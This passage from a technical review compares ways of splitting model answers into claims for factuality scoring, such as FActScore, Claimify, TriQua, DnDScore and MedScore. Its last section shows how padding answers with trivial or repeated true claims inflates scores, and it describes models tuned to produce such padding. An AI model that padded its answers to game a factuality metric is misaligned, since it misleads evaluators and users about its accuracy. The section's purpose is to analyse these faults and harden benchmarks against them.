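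These faults were more common in GPT-4's biographies than in Alpaca's, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote more complicated sentences. The original sentences supported 83% of the claims that PredPatt took from GPT-4 and 94% of those it took from Alpaca 65B. A decomposer that does worse on complicated sentences will penalize the models that write them. Removing the unsupported claims lifts GPT-4 only to second place.

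### The cost of a single error

A decomposer also determines how much each mistake lowers the factuality score. Wanner and colleagues list the claims that each method extracted from the sentence about Nash, which GPT-4 wrote. According to the sentence, Nash showed a natural talent for mathematics when he was young, and in 1948 he earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in the subject from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.

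Suppose the sentence contained one error, either in the year or in the subject of the degrees. An error-free verifier would give these scores:

| Source of the claim list | Claims | Score if the year is wrong | Score if the subject is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 89% | 33% |
| Russell/Davidson prompt | 9 | 67% | 56% |
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Wanner and colleagues, by hand | 12 | 83% | 83% |

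With the FActScore prompt, an error in the subject of Nash's degrees lowers the score six times as much as an error in the year. The prompt produces claims that repeat earlier details and add new ones. One claim is that Nash earned both degrees in mathematics, the next adds the institute, another adds its present name, and the last adds the year. Six claims therefore mention mathematics, and only one mentions 1948. FActScore's examples split sentences in the same way, so the model was following them correctly.

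With the hand-made list, the two errors carry the same penalty because the list states each detail separately for each degree. A wrong year would still carry a larger penalty here than in a sentence about one degree. No list can avoid every such choice, but when a decomposer repeats details, the penalty for an error depends on where the writer happened to put it.

### DecompScore and its preference for fine splits

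To compare decomposers, Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that are supported by the sentences they came from. The calculation resembles FActScore's, except that the verifier checks each claim against its original sentence instead of Wikipedia. The Russell/Davidson prompt scored highest at 42.3, followed by Chen and colleagues' prompt at 32.1 and the FActScore prompt at 31.7. The WiCE prompt scored lowest at 20.0, even though it had the highest share of supported claims.

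DecompScore counts supported claims because a list can be long, faithful to the text and still useful for locating errors. This works only if finer splitting is better, and a test of decomposers should help determine whether it is. The score also rises when a decomposer repeats itself. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that a model could score very highly by paraphrasing the same few claims.

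A longer list of claims can even cover less of the text. In another sentence, GPT-4 gave the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death and credited him with a "rich legacy" of suspenseful and thrilling films that still captivate and inspire both audiences and filmmakers. The Russell/Davidson prompt split this into eight claims but left out the word "rich" and the claims that the films captivate filmmakers and inspire audiences. Chen and colleagues' prompt kept everything in six claims, yet DecompScore gives the list of eight a higher score.

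Wanner and colleagues meant the measure to accompany an inspection of the claims, and used it that way. The check used to compute it is probably more valuable than the total, because it identifies claims that the decomposer invented or distorted. These can be removed before verification so that they don't count against the writer. This removed about one claim per biography with the Russell/Davidson prompt and about four with PredPatt.

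### Separate tests for separate faults

Two papers from 2025 replace the single count with several tests. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) test whether the text supports the claims, whether the claims cover the text, and whether each claim includes enough context. They don't test atomicity because splitting has no clear endpoint. A decomposer can split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, but it could go on to extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists".

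Metropolitansky and Larson's coverage test starts by listing the details in a sentence and labelling each one verifiable or not. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two verifiable details and one opinion. A good set of claims includes the numbers and leaves out "iconic". They applied their tests to three existing decomposers and to their own, Claimify. The decomposers used GPT-4o as the underlying model and were tested on answers from Microsoft Copilot. DnD, one of the three existing decomposers, splits each sentence and adds context in a single step.

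| Decomposer | Claims that the text supports | Verifiable details included | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are almost all faithful to the text, but they include little more than half of the verifiable details. Some of the omissions may come from VeriScore's stricter definition of what is verifiable. If the missing details are less accurate than the rest, VeriScore's precision is too high. SAFE and DnD have the opposite problem of extracting claims from sentences that have none. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences, so a decomposer that extracted something from every sentence would classify 63% of them correctly. DnD classified 63.7% correctly, SAFE 65.0%, VeriScore 79.0% and Claimify 91.8%.

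Claimify's good results come largely from an extra step before splitting, in which a language model deletes the unverifiable parts of each sentence. Claimify also checks for ambiguity, and if the context does not settle which reading is correct, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any model tested. Discarding these sentences is sensible for fact-checking, although a writer could benefit from it by being vague.

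In the test for context, a language model rewrites each claim with as much context as possible. The verifier searches for evidence on both versions, and the test compares the verdicts. If the text describes John Smith supporting regulation in a podcast about electric cars, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could fail verification because of something he once said about healthcare. By Metropolitansky and Larson's criteria, the two versions led to conflicting verdicts for about one claim in eight. The rate was similar for all four decomposers, so this test does little to distinguish them.

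These results deserve some caution because the people who designed the tests also designed the winning decomposer. They did check samples by hand, and agreed with 97% of the automatic coverage labels. A deeper problem is that a list of details is itself a decomposition. Someone who lists "50 stars" and "13 stripes" as two details rather than one has already decided how finely to split. The test avoids rewarding a decomposer for extra claims, but its percentages still depend on that decision.

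Huang keeps the tests for support and coverage, which *DecMetrics* calls correctness and completeness, and adds a measure of overlap. Two claims go into the same cluster if either implies the other. If P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C, the semantic entropy of the list is

$$H = -\sum_C P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

A list of n unrelated claims has a semantic entropy of log n, while n paraphrases of one claim have an entropy of zero. For the Nash sentence, semantic entropy favours the WiCE prompt's four claims, whereas DecompScore favours the FActScore prompt's nine. The nine claims form only two clusters, because the longest claim about the degrees implies all the shorter ones, and their entropy is about 0.53 with natural logarithms. The four claims imply nothing about each other and have an entropy of 1.39.

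Entropy gives no advantage to repeated claims, but it still increases with the number of distinct claims, including invented ones. In Huang's comparison, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but its correctness was 11% and its completeness 24%. Qwen3-32B had an entropy of 0.32 and scored about 95% on both correctness and completeness. Huang therefore requires high values on all three measures, but what counts as high entropy depends on the sentence, because a short one may contain only one claim.

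Huang computes these measures with a classifier trained on splits that Qwen3-32B produced, and Qwen3-32B then had the highest completeness of the models tested. The classifier is right 99% of the time on new examples made in the same way, but only 72% of the time on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence implies another, where older classifiers get 81% to 94%. A high score may partly mean that a decomposer splits text the way Qwen does.

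*DecMetrics* also describes a fault that a strong language model could easily introduce. If a text gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the decomposer corrects it, the verifier will accept the claim and the score will not reflect the error. Comparing each claim with the original sentence catches this, unless the model doing the comparison makes the same correction.

### The verifier's preferred claim size

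A decomposer can pass every test of its claim lists and still suit one verifier better than another. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, varied how much information each claim held and recorded how confident different verifiers were. Higher levels mean more information per claim, and level 0 is the finest split. A verifier based on Llama 3 8B was most confident at level 0, while a smaller one based on T5 was most confident at level 2, though both used retrieval.

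A verifier may be confidently wrong about very small claims that have lost their context. But Lu and colleagues also trained a decomposer to produce claims of the size that a given verifier handles best. On average, this raised confidence by 0.07 and accuracy by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large gain in accuracy without any change to the verifier.

Giving each verifier its own decomposer helps, but it makes scores harder to compare. A new verifier then also means a new way of counting claims, and the two effects are hard to separate. A team that only wants to find errors in its own texts can accept this. A public benchmark is probably better off choosing one decomposer and one verifier, testing them together and keeping them fixed.

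### Random variation and faulty splits

A fixed decomposer can return different claim lists for the same response. When Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half produced identical lists. In a separate check with SAFE, they scored one model twice on 64 prompts and got F1@100 results 1.5 points apart. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −2 to +5 points. For comparison, the training method they were studying improved the score by 2.7 points when they scored both models together.

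Different lists of claims can still produce similar scores. Many changes may be small, such as one claim becoming two, and random changes tend to cancel out over many answers. Suppose that extracting the claims again shifts each answer's score at random, with a standard deviation of ten points. The average over 64 answers would then typically shift by about 1.3 points, and the average over 500 answers by less than half a point. Random variation is therefore a serious problem for small test sets and for scoring single answers, but much less serious for large benchmarks.

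Faulty splits may also matter less than they seem. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) score answers to veterinary questions by checking each claim against the excerpts that the answer cites, giving more weight to claims that could harm an animal if wrong. In August 2026 they reported inspecting 120 split passages, most about a sentence long, and finding faults in 11. Five claims had drifted slightly in meaning, three passages needed further splitting, two claims contained an unresolved reference such as "it", and one list included an uninformative claim.

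They corrected the 11 lists by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of those passages changed by 0.07 on average, and three changed by more than 0.1. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006.

Kartáč and colleagues repaired obvious mistakes but kept their way of splitting, while Wanner and colleagues switched to other ways of splitting, most of which made few obvious mistakes. Their results don't necessarily conflict, because two careful decomposers can be nearly free of faults and still give scores several points apart. The veterinary result also comes from a favourable case, with a recent model, short passages and a decomposer that saw the preceding text. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 VeriScore claims, both annotators judged that 24 were not claims. VeriScore had also extracted bare song titles from one biography and marked them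 as supported.

### Judging a sentence without splitting it

Some tasks may not need a decomposer. Metropolitansky and Larson cite several earlier studies, including *Decomposition Dilemmas* by Hu, Long and Wang (2024) and *MiniCheck* by Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), as evidence that finer claims do not consistently improve fact-checking.

In results that Huang takes from *MiniCheck*, seven small verifiers checked whether documents supported statements, both whole and split by GPT-4. Splitting helped three verifiers, hurt three and made no difference to one. The changes in balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported statements equal weight, ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. When Huang replaced GPT-4 with a small decomposer trained on the *DecMetrics* measures, all seven verifiers did worse than with whole statements, by between 0.1 and 6.6 points. The best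 result, 74.7%, came from a verifier given whole statements.

These verifiers are old and small by current standards, and part of the loss comes from how the experiment combines the verdicts. The experiment counts a statement as true only if the verifier accepts every claim in it. Suppose a verifier correctly accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. It will accept all the claims in a true five-claim statement only 77% of the time. Factual precision averages the claims instead, so the same verifier would give true statements an average score of 95%. A loss on yes-or-no verdicts is therefore weak evidence that splitting hurts S/T.

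Kartáč and colleagues, by contrast, report results that favour splitting passages into claims. They had four language models score each passage without splitting it, and compared the scores with those derived from veterinary experts' labels. The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.48, whereas the same models reached 0.61 to 0.76 when they judged separate claims. But the experts had labelled only separate claims, and Kartáč and colleagues combined those labels with the same formula that their pipeline uses. The whole-passage scores were therefore compared with the result of a calculation that the models had not carried out. Nobody asked the experts for an overall judgment, so it is unclear which method would have matched one better.

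Whether to split a sentence into claims depends mostly on what the result is for. Editors need separate claims to see which part to correct, as does anyone reporting the share of an answer that is true. For a reader who only wants to know whether a sentence is safe to repeat, one verdict is enough, and a capable verifier can often give it without splitting the sentence. Checking both the claims and the whole sentence can also be useful. If every claim passes but the whole sentence fails, the splitting may have lost something, such as the fact that two details belong to the same event.

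### A test before use

The following procedure takes one person a few days and uses texts like those the decomposer will have to split.

1. **Write down what counts as one claim.** Include hard cases such as full dates, lists of adjectives and jobs held at the same time. Then fix the prompt, its examples and the model version.

2. **Check about a hundred sentences by hand.** Take them from every model in the comparison, with extra long sentences from the models that write them. Mark claims that the sentence does not support, details that are missing and references that nobody could resolve. A sample of this size gives only a rough rate. Eleven faulty passages out of 120, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 16%.

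3. **Compare the fault rates of the models.** A decomposer that distorts 5% of every model's claims is less dangerous for a ranking than one that distorts 2% of one model's claims and 10% of another's.

4. **Plant errors.** Change one year, name or subject in a correct sentence and split it again. The error should appear in the claims, because a decomposer that silently corrects it will inflate the score. Then count how many claims the error makes false. If a wrong subject spoils six claims and a wrong year spoils one, the examples in the prompt probably need rewriting.

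5. **Test the decomposer with its verifier.** Label a few hundred claims by hand, some from a fine split and some from a coarse one, and see which the verifier judges more accurately. Use accuracy for this and not the verifier's confidence.

6. **Repeat the whole run.** Score the same answers at least three times, from extraction to the final number. Differences between models that are no larger than the differences between runs are not worth reporting as a ranking. Scoring all the models in the same session, on the same prompts, makes the comparison more sensitive.

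7. **Try a second decomposer of a different fineness.** Adjust any penalty or recall target to the new number of claims first. If two models change places, the honest result is that their order depends on the decomposer.

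## Deciding how much context each claim keeps

Without decontextualization, a verifier may check a claim against the wrong person, place or date. But each detail that decontextualization adds may be wrong or absent from the evidence, in which case the verifier rejects the whole claim.

### Too little context and too much

Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model from 2023, wrote a biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, point out that the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. Because Wikipedia supports every claim, the biography scores 100%, even though no such man existed.

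Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, and gave language models passages that often mixed these people up. They scored the resulting biographies in two ways. One accepts a claim if any namesake's article supports it. The other, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the article that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that article alone. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models.

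| Model | Any namesake's article | One article per person described |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama falls from second to third. It was good at copying sentences from the passages, so nearly all its claims had a source, but it was worse than Tulu at telling apart people with the same name. The drops would probably be smaller for ordinary prompts, because Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names.

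A claim that keeps all its context has the opposite problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a short text: France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments.

RefChecker, which writes each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, extracts four claims: France is in Europe, France has a population of 64.5 million, that population was recorded in 2026, and it excludes overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two full sentences and keeps the year and the exclusion inside the population claim. TriQua also extracts two facts, but it attaches the year and the exclusion to the population triple as qualifiers, which are labelled details. A fact with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, so the text contains 1 + 3 = 4 units.

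Suppose 64.5 million is the right figure for an earlier year, so that only the year is wrong. The last column shows what happens if the year is right and the figure is wrong.

| Method | Units counted | Only the year wrong | Only the figure wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker triples | 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| VeriScore sentences | 2 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| TriQua triples with qualifiers | 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

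With VeriScore, the wrong year makes the entire population claim count as false. RefChecker and TriQua both deduct only a quarter, but RefChecker's 75% is fragile because its claim that France has a population of 64.5 million leaves out the year and the fact that the figure excludes the overseas departments. A verifier that finds a current total including those departments will reject the claim, and the score will drop to 50%. TriQua's verifier checks the figure together with its qualifiers and marks the part that is wrong.

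TriQua looks less convincing when the population figure is wrong, because it marks down only the units that contain the error. The year and the exclusion still earn credit, even though a correct date for a made-up figure isn't worth much to a reader.

### Adding just enough to identify the subject

D-FActScore needs a source with one article per person, which a web search does not provide. Most methods therefore put the context into the claim. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) sets two requirements for these claims. One is decontextuality, which means that the claim, read alone, has the meaning it had in the answer. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough if there is more than one Ann Jansson, so the claim also needs something like "the Swedish footballer".

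Minimality means choosing, among all the rewritten claims that meet this requirement, the one that the most documents support:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

Here M is the set of adequate rewrites and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. Adding Jansson's birth date and club would identify her beyond doubt, but few documents about her would fully support the rewrite. Nobody can count every document, so in practice the formula is a reason to choose common descriptions, such as "rugby player", over rare ones, such as a former club.

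Gunjal and Durrett's method prompts GPT-4 Turbo twice. The model first names the claim's subject and decides, from its own knowledge, whether others share the name and what kind of detail would distinguish them. It then takes that detail from the answer and adds it to the claim. The method can fail if the model has never heard of the namesake, and it handles only one ambiguous name per claim.

They tested the method on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's article.

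| Rewriting method | Words per claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's revision prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular Facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

All three rewriting methods help. Molecular Facts is the most accurate on unsupported claims, though not overall. Even with it, the verifier misjudged about six in ten unsupported claims. In a small hand check of 25 claims, 13 of the Molecular Facts rewrites identified the subject without unnecessary detail, compared with six for SAFE's prompt and four for the simple prompt.

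Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from surplus detail on 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They had a language model write articles that supported everything in an answer except one side detail, then looked for claims that failed only because rewriting had added that detail. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might become a claim about a *compilation* album and fail against an article that never calls it one. After checking by hand, they found this problem in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. In a biography with forty claims, that would be about one claim with SAFE's prompt and four with the simple prompt. Outside this test, such claims fail only when the added detail lacks support, so the actual losses should be smaller.

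### Showing the verifier both versions

Rewriting can also spread one error across several claims. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses an invented biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. He is an influential director, but he was not working in the 1930s. This sentence's score depends on when the context is added.

| Procedure | Claims about Tarantino | Score |
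|---|---|---|
| Split only | director; worked in 1930s cinema; highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Split, then add context | influential 1930s director; worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director; highly influential in directing in the 1930s | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Add context, then split | American filmmaker; influential director; worked in 1930s cinema; highly influential in directing | 3 of 4 (75%) |

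Adding context after splitting the text into claims copies the wrong decade into every claim, while adding it before splitting brings in "American filmmaker", which is true but already stated in the biography's opening sentence.

DnDScore keeps two versions of each claim to avoid both problems. A single prompt produces a short claim and a rewritten one, and the verifier receives both along with the source. It judges only the short claim and uses the rewritten one as context. In one biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the rewriting step wrongly added another wrestler's real name to the claim that Guerrera began his career. The rewritten claim failed when checked alone, but DnDScore accepted the short one.

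Wanner and colleagues applied several combinations to the FActScore biographies from twelve models.

| How the claims were made | Claims per biography | Each claim checked alone | Short claim checked with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both in one prompt | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

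The 33.0% is the Russell/Davidson result from the previous section, where switching to any of the other prompts moved the average by less than three points. Here the average rises by as much as 28 points. At least with this verifier, which is based on a small model from 2023, how context was handled mattered far more than how finely the text was split. Repeated claims explain little of the rise, since Core, a filter for repeated claims, lowered the highest score only from 61.5% to 59.2%.

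Context raised these scores, but taking it into account lowered Chiang and Lee's, probably because the evidence differed. FActScore's verifier is given the right person's article, so a missing name mostly makes true claims look unsupported. When the evidence covers several people with the same name, a missing detail can also make false claims look supported.

Compared with checking the short claims alone, DnDScore changed 16.5% of verdicts from unsupported to supported and 0.5% the other way. Many of these changes are probably corrections, since "Susan Sarandon has appeared in several television series" is easier to confirm than the same claim about "she". But the longer prompt may also have made the verifier more lenient, and counting changed verdicts cannot separate the two explanations. The rewriting also needs checking, because in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison this decomposer's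 claims were the least faithful to the text.

Replacing pronouns is probably enough if the verifier reads one fixed article about the right subject. If it searches the web, the claim also needs a detail that distinguishes its subject from others with the same name. In both cases, restoring context tends to create near-duplicates. The pipeline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) splits medical conclusions into claims, restores their context, and then has to remove the claims that have become redundant.

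### How much TriQua's qualifiers help

Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies that human annotators had already scored for FActScore. They ran each method with five different language models and measured how far its scores were from the human ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last two columns show TriQua with one part of its counting rule removed.

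| Language model | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua | TriQua, whole facts counted | TriQua, repeats counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.47 | 8.95 | 8.21 | 9.20 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 8.53 | 8.73 | 8.24 | 9.31 | 8.80 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8.75 | 8.83 | 8.45 | 10.07 | 8.80 |
| GLM-5 | 8.99 | 8.92 | 8.06 | 9.86 | 8.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.06 | 8.76 | 7.85 | 9.55 | 8.22 |

TriQua has the smallest error with all five models, but the gains are small. Its error is 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than VeriScore's and, with all three Qwen models, about 0.3 points lower than RefChecker's. Its scores correlate with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, though RefChecker ranks the biographies slightly better with three of the five models. All five comparisons use the same 157 biographies, so they are not independent.

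Counting each fact as a whole, qualifiers included, raises TriQua's error by 1.0 to 1.8 points and makes it worse than VeriScore with every model. TriQua's advantage therefore seems to come from partial credit rather than from extracting better facts. This test favours partial credit because the human scores were also based on small claims. A different method might win on a benchmark built from VeriScore-style sentences.

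Deduplication, which counts repeated units once, has a smaller effect of 0.3 to 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues explain it with a sentence about Ronaldo, who played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. TriQua may extract a fact for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both, which makes four units from three pieces of information. If the club were wrong and the trophies right, the sentence would score 2 of 4 with the repeat and 2 of 3 without it. Deduplication could also merge too much. If two events both have the qualifier "time: 2026", matching the text alone would count the year once, even though it could be right for one event and wrong for the other.

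TriQua has an advantage over plain triples on less formulaic text. On GPT-4's answers to LongFact questions, which cover subjects such as psychology and virology, one automatic judge rated 98.5% of TriQua's facts as supported by the text, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. The same judge rated 98.0% of VeriScore's claims as understandable on their own, compared with 95.4% of TriQua's.

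### Medical answers with conditions and advice

Many details in biographies, which consist mostly of statements about one person, keep their meaning when split into separate claims, but the conditions, instructions and reassurance in medical answers often don't. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence advising that if some tests are rare or uncommon, a patient's doctors may recommend a specialist who knows the tests better. FActScore's prompt turned this into claims that the tests are rare, that the tests are uncommon, and that "they" may recommend a specialist. The answer never said that the tests were rare or uncommon, and the last claim omits the condition.

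Other sentences have no claim to extract in their original form. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is an instruction, and "I spoke to your doctor" can't be checked against a medical textbook. Adding context doesn't fix this. When Huang and colleagues tried DnDScore's prompt, it rewrote the second example as "I spoke to the doctor responsible for your care", which can't be checked either.

MedScore's prompt includes eight worked examples and instructions for avoiding each of these faults. MedScore keeps conditions attached to the advice, turns instructions in the answer into statements and leaves out remarks about the conversation. Huang and colleagues compared it with FActScore's prompt and VeriScore on 300 answers that doctors had written on Reddit and a language model had expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. Each score below is an average over the answers from which that method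 extracted at least one claim.

| | FActScore prompt | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Valid claims in three hand-checked answers | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |
| Score against medical literature | 45.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Score against GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32.0% | 70.5% | 81.9% |
| Score against the doctor's original reply | 80.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

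FActScore's prompt produces seven times as many claims as VeriScore, but most of its claims in the three hand-checked answers were invalid. Invalid claims probably explain much of its low score, which is therefore a poor measure of the answers' medical accuracy. VeriScore's few claims were nearly all valid, but it extracted none from 44 of the answers, and a score based on four claims leaves most of a long answer unchecked. MedScore found about three times as many valid claims as VeriScore in the hand-checked answers, though three answers are too few for a reliable rate.

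MedScore's designers also defined what counts as a valid claim, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) report in the July version of *MedScore* that the method also works on non-medical text without changes. Anyone scoring a new kind of text should still read the claims from a few answers before trusting the percentage.

### True claims that mislead together

A text can be misleading even if every claim extracted from it is true and has all the context it needs. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the causal link between them is false. If a decomposer extracts only the two halves, the sentence scores 100% because the link is never checked.

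Changing the order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence, although all three events happened.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. A program shuffled the events, and the model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% were. Human annotators checked 200 of the stories and found that at least 98% kept the events themselves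 unchanged.

One test measured how often a method scores a true summary above a shuffled one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as its language model, did so 50.5% of the time. The same model did so 64.2% of the time when it compared the whole summary with the source. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but a stronger verifier would hardly help FActScore, because the claims it receives leave out the order.

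Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, adds a check on the order. It separates events from descriptions, verifies both, and sorts the supported events once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text. The score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where α is the share of claims that describe events, S_E and S_D are the factual precision of events and descriptions, and S_EO is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a text has four events and one description, all supported, but three of the six pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its factual precision is 100%, while its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%.

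DoveScore reached 65.3% on MontageLie, far above FActScore but only one point above the same model given the whole text. It scored 57.9% on the hardest versions. It detects only changes in order, so it would miss the false "because" about Mount Fuji.

Some extraction methods try to write such connections into the claims. The prompt in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), for example, restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison. This should help when the text states the connection, but many misleading texts only imply it. In an example from *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026), a sentence about John's fight with Marilyn and their breakup is misleading if he had already decided to leave her before they fought. A decomposer could extract "John left Marilyn because of the fight", but the writer could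 fairly object that the sentence does not say so. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth, and notes that even a truth-preserving split might lose what the original implied.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a verifier that checks one claim at a time has no full list of facts to compare against. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among several AI models, found that dropping caveats, conditions or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many facts survive. It tested for this by giving a language model the full list of facts from a news article and the shortened list, and asking whether the shortened one would seriously mislead a reader.

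## Handling trivial, repeated and off-topic claims

Adding many statements that nobody would dispute can raise the factuality score of an answer full of errors, making it look more accurate. An answer can also mislead when all its claims are true, if it leaves out a caveat.

### How padding dilutes errors

Suppose an answer has T claims, S of them supported, and the writer adds m more that the verifier accepts. Factual precision becomes

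$$\frac{S+m}{T+m} = 1 - \frac{T-S}{T+m}$$

The number of unsupported claims, T − S, stays the same while the total grows. Setting the new score equal to a target p and solving for m gives the amount of padding needed:

$$m = \frac{pT - S}{1-p}$$

An answer with 10 of 20 claims supported scores 50%. Adding 30 trivial true claims raises the score to 80% (40 of 50) without correcting any of the ten unsupported claims.

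| Target score | Trivial truths added | New count |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 15 of 25 |
| 80% | 30 | 40 of 50 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 of 100 |
| 95% | 180 | 190 of 200 |

Padding a response with a few supported claims slightly lowers its share of errors, but halving that share always requires doubling the total number of claims. F1@K does not protect against padding, because its recall term rises with the number of supported claims.

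The formula assumes that the verifier accepts all the padding. If it accepts only a share q, then m = (pT − S)/(q − p), and padding can raise the score toward q but not past it. With q = 0.9, the example answer needs 60 added claims to reach 80%. Padding lowers the score of an answer that starts above q.

Repeating true claims also raises the score, while repeating errors lowers it. Decomposers can introduce repetition that isn't in the writer's text. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the museum were mediocre, the first two claims would still be true and the score would be 50%.

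### Models tuned to write padding

Changing the prompt can be enough to inflate a factuality score. In the published version of their paper on Core, a method for filtering claims, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare two texts about the French footballer Adil Rami. An ordinary biography scored 81.5%, while a text written to a prompt asking for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words, scored 100%.

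In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote two texts about each of five people, one made of trivial truths and the other repeating a single easy fact. The trivial truths include that the photographer Toyoko Tokiwa has weight and that the actor Song Kang won't live forever. One of the repetitive texts gives the actress Kalki Koechlin's nationality in twenty different wordings. They also tuned models to write such texts by default.

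Jiang and colleagues gave these examples to Mistral-7B, a small open model, which wrote similar texts about people from a new set of 1,024 who have Wikipedia articles. They then tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these texts. After tuning, both models produced padding when given an ordinary request for a biography.

Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0% for ordinary biographies to 83.0% for uninformative ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with uninformative text, 28 points above Mistral's score for ordinary biographies. It scored only 35.4% with repetitive text, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

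Even the uninformative texts scored well below 100%. Some of their claims may have been false, and a verifier may also reject obvious truths, since Wikipedia rarely mentions that someone can breathe. If 83% of padding claims pass, the answer with 10 of 20 claims supported would need about 200 extra claims to reach 80%, instead of 30. A strict verifier makes padding much less effective, but it does so by rejecting true claims.

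Jiang and colleagues also added padding to answers that contained deliberate errors. They extracted the supported claims from a model's answers and used GPT-3.5 to make each one false with a probability of one half. GPT-4o then merged the claims into a readable summary, and the team added sentences from the tuned models. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough for the corrupted summaries to score higher on FActScore than the clean answers.

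These experiments show that padding can inflate the score. They do not show that ordinary training inflates it, because Jiang and colleagues trained the models directly on examples of padding and never rewarded them for a high score. (A later section covers rewards that pay for filler.)

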